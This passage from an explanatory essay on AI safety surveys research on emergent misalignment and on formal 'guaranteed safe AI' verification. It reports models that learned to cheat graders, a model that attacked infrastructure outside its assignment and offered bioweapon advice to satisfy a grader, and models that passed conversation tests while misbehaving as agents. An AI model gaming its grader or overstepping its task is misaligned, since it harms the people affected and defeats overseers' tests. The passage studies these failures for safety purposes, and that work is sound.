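Research on "emergent misalignment" shows how large such side effects can be. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The original model gave almost no such answers.

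The side effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was just as insecure. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore seems to matter more than their content, so a developer who checks only the content could miss the danger.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and even a model with half a billion parameters was affected.

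In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that it knew to be vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked infrastructure outside its assignment and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Because Anthropic chose the tasks for their faults, the experiment shows what faulty training can do, but not how often ordinary retraining has this effect.

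The spread can also be beneficial. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore the alignment of a model that had become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat in training. Safety training on ordinary conversations made these models behave well in conversations, but they still misbehaved when working as agents, so a developer who tested only conversations would have approved them. More varied safety training was effective.

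These findings are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that retraining can often remove a chosen failure. Removing that failure does not necessarily reduce the total error, and a developer can check whether it does only for the behaviour that the tests cover.

thezvi warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Each time a developer trains against a test, a good result becomes weaker evidence about behaviour the test does not cover. Newer Claude models have improved only partly. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, although it found some evidence that additional alignment training had helped.

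### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to supply what language models lack, an explicit model of the world with stated uncertainty. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes,
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

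The proof can be probabilistic. Suppose the specification allows an AI-controlled vehicle to leave its limits on at most 1 percent of trips. The world model gives a range of 1 to 3 percent for the chance of strong wind, without favouring any value in that range. If the vehicle leaves its limits on 20 percent of windy trips and on no other trips, the verifier uses the worst value and obtains 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.6 percent, so the vehicle passes. If strong wind occurs on 10 percent of trips, the true rate is 2 percent, and the vehicle exceeds the 1 percent limit because the world model was wrong, even though the proof contains no mistake.

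Dalrymple and colleagues consider world models ranging from trained simulators that nobody can inspect to models that people have fully audited or derived from physical laws. Their proposal therefore applies the error bound to the world model instead of the AI system. This helps if the world model is easier to check than the system itself. A monitor could then compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and a mismatch could trigger a fallback and retraining of the world model.

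Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible for the most important risks. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, so they give strong guarantees about the physical world only if the model and its starting data are accurate enough. For example, a proof that a substance cannot harm people would need a model of human biology far more complete than any that exists. Proponents can reply that engineers already verify aircraft and chips with simplified models, but engineers designed those machines to be predictable, unlike the people who talk to a chatbot.

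There has been some theoretical progress. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to bound the probability of harm when several theories of the world fit the data. One of their methods multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and bases the bound on the theory with the largest product:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm under the theory | Product |
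|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Gusts | 0.09 | 20% | 0.018 |
| Storm | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is about 2.8 percent, so a rule that accepts up to 5 percent would allow the action. The cautious method selects the gust theory, estimates the chance at 20 percent and blocks the action. If the storm theory is true, even this estimate is too low. The bound eventually becomes valid as data accumulate, assuming that the observations are independent and the true theory is on the list. Calculating the probabilities for a large AI system is still an unsolved problem.

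Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the broader approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began under Dalrymple's direction. The most plausible early uses are tasks with known physics and a clear safety limit. For example, an agent could propose speeds for the vehicle while a verified filter keeps it within 0.05 m of its target. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, developers would have to write a specification that distinguishes support from sycophancy, then model how each answer affects the reader.
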